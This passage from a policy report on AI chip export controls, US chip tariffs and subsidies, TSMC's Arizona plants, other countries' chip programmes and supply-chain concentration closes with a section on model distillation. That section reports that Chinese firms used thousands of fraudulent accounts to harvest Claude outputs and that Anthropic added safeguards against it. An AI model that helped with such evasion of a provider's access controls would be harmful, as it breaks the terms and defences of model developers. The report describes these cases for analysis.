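| Cottier and Bye, November 2026 | One leading data centre in each country | 14 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | A year's output of Nvidia and Huawei | 25 times |

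The first estimate is low because it counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. It also assumes Huawei would make 1.9 million chips in 2024 and 2025, which now looks too high. The difference between 7 or 9 times and 25 times shows how much China still depends on foreign chips. The compute China rents abroad is by itself about equal to Huawei's 2026 output.

The compute that one Chinese company can gather in one place may also be a better measure than the national total. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough for one company to match the leading American ones, which it could probably manage in 2025, when the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. The argument weakens as training runs grow to millions of chips.

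### The case that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Few Chinese AI companies had a reason to buy domestic chips, which were worse and came with unfamiliar software, until the controls restricted access to foreign ones. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu told an audience in 2025 that the restrictions had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence. Huawei gained customers and SMIC gained orders, and both can use the experience to improve.

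Feedback from customers may matter most for software. Nvidia's software is good partly because the most demanding AI companies have spent years finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei, since the controls push them to use its chips and a shortage of compute makes them work hard to get the most out of each one. The process has not gone far. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not finish the run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

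The controls also weakened a source of American influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that China depends on the United States if it runs its AI on American chips, and that tighter controls speed up its search for alternatives. The reversals over the H20 may have encouraged this search more than a consistent ban would have, because they showed Chinese buyers that Washington could cut off even chips it had approved, and resuming sales does not fully restore their trust.

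Rhodium Group argues that the scale of China's protected home market lets its firms cut costs and pay for research and larger factories, and that no single Western market can match its demand. South Korea's subsidised firms made most of their gains decades after receiving their loans. By that standard, it is far too early to judge the controls by Huawei's output in 2026.

### The case that the controls are working

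Supporters reply that extra effort matters only if it produces competitive chips. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith told the Senate that American and allied controls were a significant reason China's best AI chips were falling further behind. Each constraint Epoch AI identifies can be traced to these controls. Huawei lacks memory because of the 2024 rule, and SMIC lacks density because it cannot buy EUV machines.

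China has made more progress where it can still buy foreign tools. Huawei plans to get round SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of circuitry on another, and the export controls do not cover most of the bonding equipment this requires. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Chinese packaging companies also have decades of experience working for foreign customers. Huawei has already used stacking in a phone chip and plans to use it in AI chips in 2030. This is only one comparison, and stacking may be easier than building an EUV machine, but it fits the earlier evidence that access to technology mattered more than protection.

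The captive market also looks less important on this view. Chinese chipmakers in 2026 can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, so more customers would not increase output until the chipmakers had more memory and better yields. Beijing could also have created a captive market at any time by banning imports, but it could not have produced machines like ASML's by decree.

CNAS (2026), a security think tank that supports the controls, also argues that during a shortage, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies and their allies. American Compass argues that the controls are meant to keep the largest possible lead in total compute, and that selling chips to China gives up some of that lead for short-term profit.

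Some of the most vocal advocates on each side have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Anthropic, which calls for tighter controls on compute, competes with the Chinese companies that would lose access to it.

The controls don't explain all of the gap. Brookings points out that Chinese AI companies are also short of capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. The controls may have caused some of this difference, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to raise the money.

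The two cases conflict less than they seem to. The controls probably increased Chinese demand for domestic chips, and they have so far kept those chips well behind. The two sides disagree about whether Chinese firms can use those orders to improve their technology before the lead stops mattering. Supporters of tighter controls believe that AI that speeds up AI research could soon make the lead decisive, so they care most about the next few years. Opponents tend to expect slower change, which would give China time to catch up.

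### Listed companies and the Cold War

Nobody has a good comparison group for the Chinese chip industry as a whole, but economists have studied listed companies affected by export controls. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) looked at American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls. These suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new customers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell.

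This is good evidence that controls are costly for the country that imposes them. It also suggests that they protect Chinese producers from more competition than the rules require, because some American firms leave the market altogether. But the study measures American companies and does not show whether Chinese ones became better at production. In studies of earlier Chinese subsidies, Branstetter and his co-authors found more spending on research without clear gains in productivity, which is a reason not to treat Huawei's spending as evidence of catch-up.

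The closest precedent for the controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Soviet computer makers had a captive market throughout. From the late 1960s they concentrated on copying IBM's machines, and Soviet agents bought or stole Western equipment, much as France had once spied on British cotton mills. The Soviet industry still fell further behind, because copies took years to finish and by then the originals were out of date.

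The Soviet failure shows that being cut off does not by itself create a competitive industry, but it is a poor guide to China's prospects. Soviet factories answered to planners, whereas Huawei competes with Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers for both customers and memory. Chinese engineers also worked with foreign equipment and customers for decades before 2022. After the Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1960, the Chinese steel plants that had already received training kept improving. But steelmaking changed slowly, while SMIC has to keep up with chip technology that advances every two or three years.

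### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how American policy would affect the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then narrows. In the second, the government and Congress strictly enforce the limits on rented compute, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. This doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 to 12 times. Rhodium Group thinks neither policy makes sense without a crackdown on smuggling and unregulated rentals. The outcome by 2030 depends on how fast China expands its own chip production. The last two columns of the table express the gaps as units of Chinese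 compute per 100 units in the United States.

| | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, strong expansion | Chinese compute, weak | Chinese compute, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times | 20 | 33 |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times | 6 | 20 |

A strong expansion of domestic chip production adds about the same amount of compute under either policy, 13 or 14 units. It matters far more under tight controls, which remove rented and imported chips and leave China with little other compute. Domestic production then determines whether China has a twentieth or a fifth as much compute as the United States.

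The table also allows a rough test of the argument that controls backfire. Tighter controls reduce China's compute by about 14 units, and a strong expansion instead of a weak one raises it by about 14. If tightening turned a weak expansion into a strong one, China would have 20 units under either policy, and by 2030 the controls would have achieved nothing except to make China self-sufficient. If tightening did not affect the expansion, it would leave China with much less compute whether the expansion was weak or strong. This calculation assumes that American compute grows at the same rate under both policies, which may not hold if American cloud companies build more to serve Chinese customers.

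Epoch AI's findings suggest that export controls are unlikely to backfire before 2030. Tighter controls on finished chips would increase demand for Chinese ones, but Chinese firms are short of memory and manufacturing capacity, which both depend on machines that take years to build or copy. The controls could still backfire if officials tightened the rules on chips while allowing exports of the equipment to make them, because Chinese firms would then have both a captive market and the means to supply it.

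Rhodium Group expects neither scenario to happen in full. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep the United States from committing to either course. Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance.

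## Chip tariffs, subsidies and public stakes in the United States and other countries, 2022–2026

The United States can restrict China's supply of AI chips because American companies design the best ones, but it relies on other countries to make them. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of AI chips, and Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced processors. Since 2022 the US government has used grants, tax credits, tariffs and a shareholding in the chipmaker Intel to bring more production home.

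Juhász says infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". The United States is at the frontier in chip design and AI models, so its firms in those fields have no foreign leader to catch up with. It is behind in chip manufacturing, where the argument could apply. But Intel led the world in chipmaking until the 2010s, so it is not a typical infant-industry firm, and the largest new American plants belong to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads now. TSMC already knows how to make advanced chips, but it is uncertain whether it can make them as cheaply in Arizona as in Taiwan.

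### The CHIPS Act and the Intel stake

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It provided $39 billion to subsidise factories, about $11 billion for research, and a 25 per cent tax credit for chip plants and equipment, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. The Biden administration promised about $7.9 billion in grants to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC, $6.2 billion to Micron and $4.7 billion to South Korea's Samsung. It paid the grants in instalments as companies reached agreed stages of construction and production. These conditions were a weaker test of performance than South Korea's export targets, because a finished factory can still be uncompetitive.

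The tax credit is probably worth more to TSMC than the grant. The grant was about a tenth of the $65 billion that the company then planned to spend in Arizona, while the credit covers 35 per cent of eligible spending. Nobody has established how much investment either caused. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, notes that TSMC announced its American factories in 2020, two years before the Act, although it was already seeking public money to cover the extra cost.

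In August 2025 the Trump administration bought 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money the government had promised the company as grants but not yet paid. Taxpayers now gain if Intel recovers, which addresses the complaint that subsidies leave the public with the losses and shareholders with the profits. But the government also gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has less power to insist on results than it had when it was giving grants.

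The stake also gives the government a financial interest in its trade policy, since a tariff on chips from Taiwan could raise the value of its Intel shares. A higher share price would therefore be poor evidence that Intel had caught up. A better test is whether companies that could buy from TSMC choose Intel instead. Intel began production with its most advanced process in Arizona in 2025, mainly for its own products.

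### A narrow tariff and a wider threat

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports after the Commerce Department has investigated their effect on national security (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*). In January 2026 President Trump used it to put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow range of advanced chips. The duty applies to chips such as Nvidia's H200 that pass through the United States on their way to China, which helps the government collect its share of those sales. It exempts chips for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026.

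This exemption may not last. A review that could end it was due on 1 July, but the administration had not published it by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh 2026) described a proposal to tax consumer electronics and servers. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in America (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

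In early December 2026 the administration was still threatening higher tariffs. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of rates of up to 300 per cent for companies that do not build in the United States. The US Trade Representative separately proposed duties of up to 25 per cent on South Korean products, partly because two Korean companies supply more than 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main kind of computer memory.

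Under a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan, a Taiwanese company building an American plant can import 2.5 times the plant's planned output free of the chip duty. Once the plant is running, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The plant's own 20,000 would make up the difference, keeping the company's duty-free supply at 50,000.

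A tariff with this kind of relief does little to protect Intel from TSMC and mainly gives TSMC a reason to move some production to the United States. China's tariff on cars brought in foreign factories in the same way in the 1980s, although they mostly assembled imported kits. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese analysts who doubt that tariffs alone can reshape such a global industry.

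### What a tariff would add to the cost of AI

Chips and the servers that hold them are the largest expense in an AI data centre. If companies go on using the same mix of inputs and foreign suppliers do not cut their prices, the proportional rise in total cost is

ΔC/C = θ × t

where θ is the input's share of the cost and t is the tariff. An estimate by Epoch AI, cited by Akimitsu, puts servers at 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. A 25 per cent tariff on all of them would therefore raise the total cost by 15 per cent, and a fixed budget would buy 13 per cent less compute.

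A 25 per cent duty on the imports that Hsiao counted would come to about $36 billion in six months, nearly as much as all the factory grants in the CHIPS Act. Most of this would go to the treasury, so the country would not lose it. But AI companies could avoid the duty by building data centres abroad. The tariff would also work against the export controls by making American compute more expensive. Nineteenth-century tariffs on iron harmed American tinplate makers in a similar way.

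Export controls can also hinder new factories. Lee reports that Solidigm, a subsidiary of the Korean memory maker SK hynix, cancelled two plants in New York worth about $45 billion. SK hynix had hoped to help pay for them by expanding its factory in Dalian, China, but Washington had not granted licences to send American equipment there. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, with mass production due in the second half of 2029. If the United States put a tariff on Korean memory before then, prices would rise and this plant could not yet supply an American alternative.

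### TSMC's output and yields in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona plants are the most important result so far. The company raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, and to $265 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) credits the latest increase to the trade deal with Taiwan and expects 12 factories and packaging plants. Associated Press' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) cites demand for AI chips and worries about dependence on Taiwan. All three probably contributed, but no comparison separates their effects. When Trump announced a total of $365 billion at a ceremony in December, TSMC replied that the figure was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

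Production is a better measure than pledges. TSMC's first Arizona plant began mass production in late 2024 with a 4-nanometre process. AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors containing chips from Arizona, according to a Taiwanese report, 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). TSMC's second plant will use a 3-nanometre process, and the company has brought forward the start of production there to the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

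Taiwan will still keep most of the advanced production. TSMC plans to build 13 new factories and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six abroad. IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026) cites a Taiwanese economist who expected less than 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029. He made the estimate before the latest $100 billion pledge, but few of the plants funded by that pledge are likely to be running by 2029.

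Fortune (2024) reported that early yields at TSMC's factory in the United States were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese factories. If Taiwan's yield was 80 per cent, this would lower the cost of each working chip by about 5 per cent. The yield figure came from a TSMC executive and covered only early production, with a process that Taiwanese factories had already spent years improving. It is still good evidence that a company can move its know-how to the United States.

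### Why Arizona costs more

Estimates of the extra cost of production in Arizona vary widely. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* lists several, from AMD's 5–20 per cent to SemiAnalysis's $16,123 a wafer, compared with $6,681 in Taiwan. They probably measure different things, such as the price a customer pays and TSMC's own costs.

Judging by its accounts, TSMC's costs seem to be much higher abroad for now. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TrendForce, a market-research firm, reports that the company expects its overseas plants to lower this margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first, and by 3 to 4 later. Without those plants, the margin would be about 70 per cent and production costs about 30 per cent of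 revenue.

If overseas costs were 10 per cent higher, moving all of TSMC's production abroad would lower the margin by only 3 points. Since most production is still in Taiwan, the extra cost must be much larger. For example, if overseas plants earned a tenth of revenue at the same prices, a fall of 2.5 points would imply that their costs were 55 per cent of their revenue, rather than 30 per cent. This calculation covers TSMC's other overseas plants as well as Arizona, and includes the cost of new equipment, which is highest per chip while a plant is still increasing production.

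Some of the gap may close as suppliers arrive and workers gain experience, but experience does not remove differences in wages, construction costs and regulation. SemiAnalysis reports that WaferTech, TSMC's earlier American plant, took four years to run normally, and that its profit margin on identical products stayed 20 to 25 per cent below that of TSMC's Taiwanese plants.

A high-cost plant can still make money when chips are scarce. TSMC recorded about NT$14.6 billion ($460 million) in income from its Arizona plant in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. That profit depends on strong demand and public support, so it doesn't show that the plant could compete with Taiwan on price.

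### The engineers

TSMC has moved people between Taiwan and the United States to pass on tacit knowledge. Nearly 100 of its first American recruits and their family members went to Tainan, Taiwan, for a 12-to-18-month training programme, according to GPEC's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*. 9to5Mac, citing *The New York Times*, reports that about half of the roughly 2,200 Arizona employees at the end of 2024 had come from Taiwan. Sohail, a technology reporter, writes that American engineers are now going to Taiwan to learn the 3- and 2-nanometre processes.

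According to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026), more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year assignments. TSMC also faced visa delays, labour shortages, complicated regulations and limited water. Yields at the second plant will be a better test of what American staff have learned if many of those engineers have left by then.

South Korean firms bought training from foreign engineers in the 1970s and gained the knowledge themselves, while in Arizona, American workers are learning inside a Taiwanese company. These workers may later take their skills to Intel or to suppliers, as workers from China's car joint ventures took theirs to other firms, but nobody has measured whether this is happening.

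### What other countries are trying to obtain

Other followers have quite different aims. The table gives the main public programmes, with dates for the results.

| Programme | Aim | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, Japan | Mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027 | About 1.7 trillion yen ($12 billion) of state support approved by 2025 | Working test transistors, July 2025 |
| EU Chips Act | 20 per cent of the world chip market by 2030 | €43 billion, public and private | Official forecast of 11.7 per cent by 2030 |
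| India Semiconductor Mission | First large chip factories | 760 billion rupees ($10 billion) | Ten approved projects by August 2025, mostly packaging |
| IndiaAI Mission | Cheap compute and Indian models | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) | About 38,000 processors for hire by 2025 |
| South Korea's national models | Reach 95 per cent of the performance of leading models | About 530 billion won ($390 million) | Two of five teams eliminated, January 2026 |
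| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Large supplies of American AI chips | Purchases by state-backed companies | US approval for up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, November 2025 |

Japan has the hardest task, because Japanese-owned factories had stopped at about 40 nanometres and Rapidus is trying to skip several generations. It licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM and sent about 150 engineers to New York to learn it. Taiwan had bought its first process from RCA in much the same way, but RCA was using that process in its own factories. IBM sold its chip factories in 2015 and has never mass-produced 2-nanometre chips, so it can teach Rapidus how to make the transistors but has no commercial experience of raising yields with this process.

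In 2025 the European Court of Auditors said the EU was very unlikely to reach its target of 20 per cent of world chip production, citing the European Commission's own forecast of 11.7 per cent, up from 9.8 per cent in 2022. Germany had promised Intel about €10 billion for a factory in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled it in 2025. A more modest venture in Dresden between TSMC and three European chip companies will make older kinds of chips that European car makers need, with about €5 billion of public money. Unlike the ESPRIT programme of the 1980s, it gives European firms a partner that already knows how to run the process. The Commission began preparing a second chip act in 2025.

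India is starting further behind and aiming lower. Its largest project is a factory that the Tata group is building with a process from the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. Manufacturers elsewhere have used such processes for many years, so India can learn from people with production experience. The central government pays up to half the cost of approved projects, a high share. The packaging plants can train workers before the country has advanced factories. The government's separate AI mission rents out processors for less than a dollar an hour, which helps researchers but does not teach Indian firms to make chips.

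South Korea already has leading memory chip makers and wants its own AI models. It regularly reviews the teams competing to build them and drops the weakest, which resembles the discipline Alice Amsden saw in its earlier industrial policy. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, partly because its model used a component from China's Alibaba. Barring such components promotes independence, but it also makes teams repeat work that others have published.

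The Gulf states are buying the use of advanced technology rather than the ability to produce it. This gets them compute quickly, but they still depend on American licences and will need new chips within a few years. Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machinery without training eventually lost their advantage. The Gulf companies could do better if they train engineers to build AI systems with these chips, but their chip purchases do not show whether they are doing so.

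### Where the supply chain is most concentrated

These programmes apply to different steps in the supply chain, some of which have far fewer suppliers than others. Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, based on three firms with shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent (3,249 + 484 + 441). Dividing 10,000 by this score shows that the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.4 equal-sized suppliers.

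| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
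| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The scores for minerals treat each country as one supplier, while the other scores compare firms, so the table somewhat exaggerates the difference between minerals and the rest. AI models score about 5,500 when counted by developers' nationality, because most come from the United States or China. The score by use is based on a single online platform and is only a rough guide.

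Whether concentration is measured by firm or by country also matters for judging TSMC's plants in Arizona. If 15 per cent of the company's most advanced production moved there and the rest stayed in Taiwan, its index by country would fall from 10,000 to 7,450 (85² + 15²), while the index by firm would not change. The plants reduce the danger from a war or earthquake in Taiwan, but not the dependence on TSMC.

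### What new capacity could change

Lithography is the hardest layer to change, because a second company would have to learn to build machines that only ASML can make. Packaging is easier to relocate, and TSMC and SK hynix plan to do some of it in the United States. In memory, Samsung and Micron already compete with SK hynix and could expand, though new plants take years to build.

Akimitsu compares how concentrated mineral reserves, mining and processing are across countries. For graphite, the index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. China holds about a third of the reserves but processes almost all the graphite. Akimitsu concludes that companies and governments created this concentration, so policy can reduce it.

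A monopoly can be hard to break even when it does not depend on geology. No government has been able to copy ASML's machines, for example. Breaking a monopoly is easier when the knowledge and equipment are available elsewhere. This is the case for gallium, because Western refineries already process the aluminium ore that contains it and could add equipment to recover it. By one estimate in the study, existing aluminium and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production. Rare earths from China are harder to replace, because much of the processing experience is there and there are few good substitutes. Cobalt is easier to avoid, since more than half of electric-car batteries now contain none.

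New producers also need protection from price cuts. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Akimitsu recommends guaranteed purchases or a minimum price, so that lenders will finance a refinery. Similarly, in July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the rare-earth mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years.

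### The security case for paying more

Unlike an infant industry, a secure supply can be worth paying for even if it never makes a profit, much as insurance can. Extra spending on it is worthwhile if

x < p × a × L

where x is the yearly extra cost, p is the chance of losing foreign supplies in a given year, L is the loss if that happens, and a is the share of that loss that home production would prevent. Suppose home production costs an extra $10 billion a year and a cut-off would cost the country $1 trillion. If home plants would prevent a fifth of the loss, they are worth the money when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 5 per cent. If they would prevent only a twentieth, the chance has to be above 20 per cent.

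The value of a is therefore crucial, and for Arizona it is uncertain. Its plants could keep making chips if ships stopped leaving Taiwan, but they would still need foreign memory, machines and spare parts, and TSMC does most of its research in Taiwan. Training local engineers and building packaging plants nearby would make the insurance more valuable, even if neither made chips cheaper.

The extra cost also differs greatly between layers. Akimitsu points out that gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost. If it made up 0.1 per cent, a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.9 per cent to the cost of the chip, whereas running out could stop production. Buying gallium from outside China is therefore a cheap way to protect against a shortage, even at a much higher price. Doing the same for advanced chips is expensive because they make up so much of the cost of AI.

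The security argument can justify support that fails Mill's test, because it does not require Arizona to match Taiwan's costs. But it is no reason to expect the support to end. Supporters who promise a competitive industry need evidence that the cost gap is closing, and high yields alone are not enough to show that.

Security alone doesn't justify a tariff either. Suppose American plants make 15 per cent of the chips the country uses, at a cost 30 per cent above the import price. A subsidy covering the difference would cost 4.5 per cent of what the country would spend on chips at import prices. A tariff high enough to close the same gap would raise the price of every chip by 30 per cent. Exempting companies that build in America avoids much of this increase if their duty-free allowances cover most American chip imports.

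## Whether the lessons carry over to frontier AI models

A country needs chips to build frontier AI models, and people who know how to train them. This knowledge crosses borders much more easily than a chip factory. American companies accuse Chinese companies of taking some of it without permission, and the Chinese government replies that such learning is normal in the industry.

### How model-building knowledge spreads

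To build a language model, a company adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. It then trains the model further on worked examples and on tasks whose answers software can check. Much of this know-how is codified in published papers and code, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Users can run and adapt such a model, but they can't tell from the weights which data the developer chose or which experiments failed.

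The rest is largely tacit. Experienced researchers can judge which ideas will still work at a larger scale and what to do when a training run on thousands of chips goes wrong. They take these skills with them when they change employers.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples of how quickly others can follow a breakthrough. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own versions within months. But copying has not replaced learning from experience, as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still spend much more on compute for experiments than on their final training runs.

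China has far more trained people than most followers had in the past. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a sample of authors at a leading AI conference in 2025, of whom 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. China therefore has plenty of absorptive capacity, but American companies can outbid Chinese ones for some of the best people. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

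### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original method, published in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Training minimises

L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w and q(w) is the student's. A company that pays to use a rival's model usually sees only the text. In that case p is 1 for the word the teacher chose and 0 for all others, so the student gets less information from each word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this version as training on synthetic data.

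AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and distillation does not take much text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough to distil R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. It estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. The table shows how R1 and four smaller models trained on its outputs did on two mathematics tests and one science test.

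| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller student models kept most of the easier skill but lost much of the harder ones. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

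Distillation also transfers a model's abilities without the knowledge of how to build it. Brazil's computer makers had the same problem when they copied finished American machines. A company that wants to overtake the developer of the model it distilled still has to learn to run its own large-scale training.

### The accusations and the replies

When DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign than those three combined, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba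 of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

The US government then made its own accusations. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September three security agencies named six Chinese companies and said Beijing was probably aware of the practice, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

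EconoTimes lists figures from a report that Anthropic published in September. They cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
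| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

If Anthropic traced the accounts correctly, these companies collected a great deal of text. The figures don't show how much it improved their models.

China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation and that American companies have distilled Chinese models. The American company Thinking Machines, for example, trained its Inkling model on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Kimi K2.5 is an open model that Thinking Machines could legally learn from, while OpenAI and Anthropic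 forbid rivals to use their models' outputs this way. The two governments therefore disagree mainly about permission and fake accounts, not about the technique.

One Chinese expert called Anthropic's accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). List made the same charge against Britain. The comparison has some merit, because American companies trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

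How much distillation helped is also in dispute. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security expert quoted by Just Security, thinks it partly explains China's rapid progress. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, saw no evidence for the claim about Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped. He thinks distillation is useful for starting a model off in a new subject, but matters less now that models get more of their final performance from reinforcement learning, in which they improve by trial and error. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without distillation.

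The next Chinese models will provide some evidence. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese companies still keep pace in 2027, distillation from Claude was probably not essential. If they fall behind, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards or a shortage of chips caused it.

### Has American pressure made China more self-reliant?

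Two studies from 2026 look at whether China is becoming less dependent on American technology and science. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Forks are copies that programmers make of a project to use or change it. The study covered the weeks around three rounds of American export controls and the CHIPS Act. After these events, weekly forks of each language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 among developers classed as Chinese and 0.012 among those classed as American.

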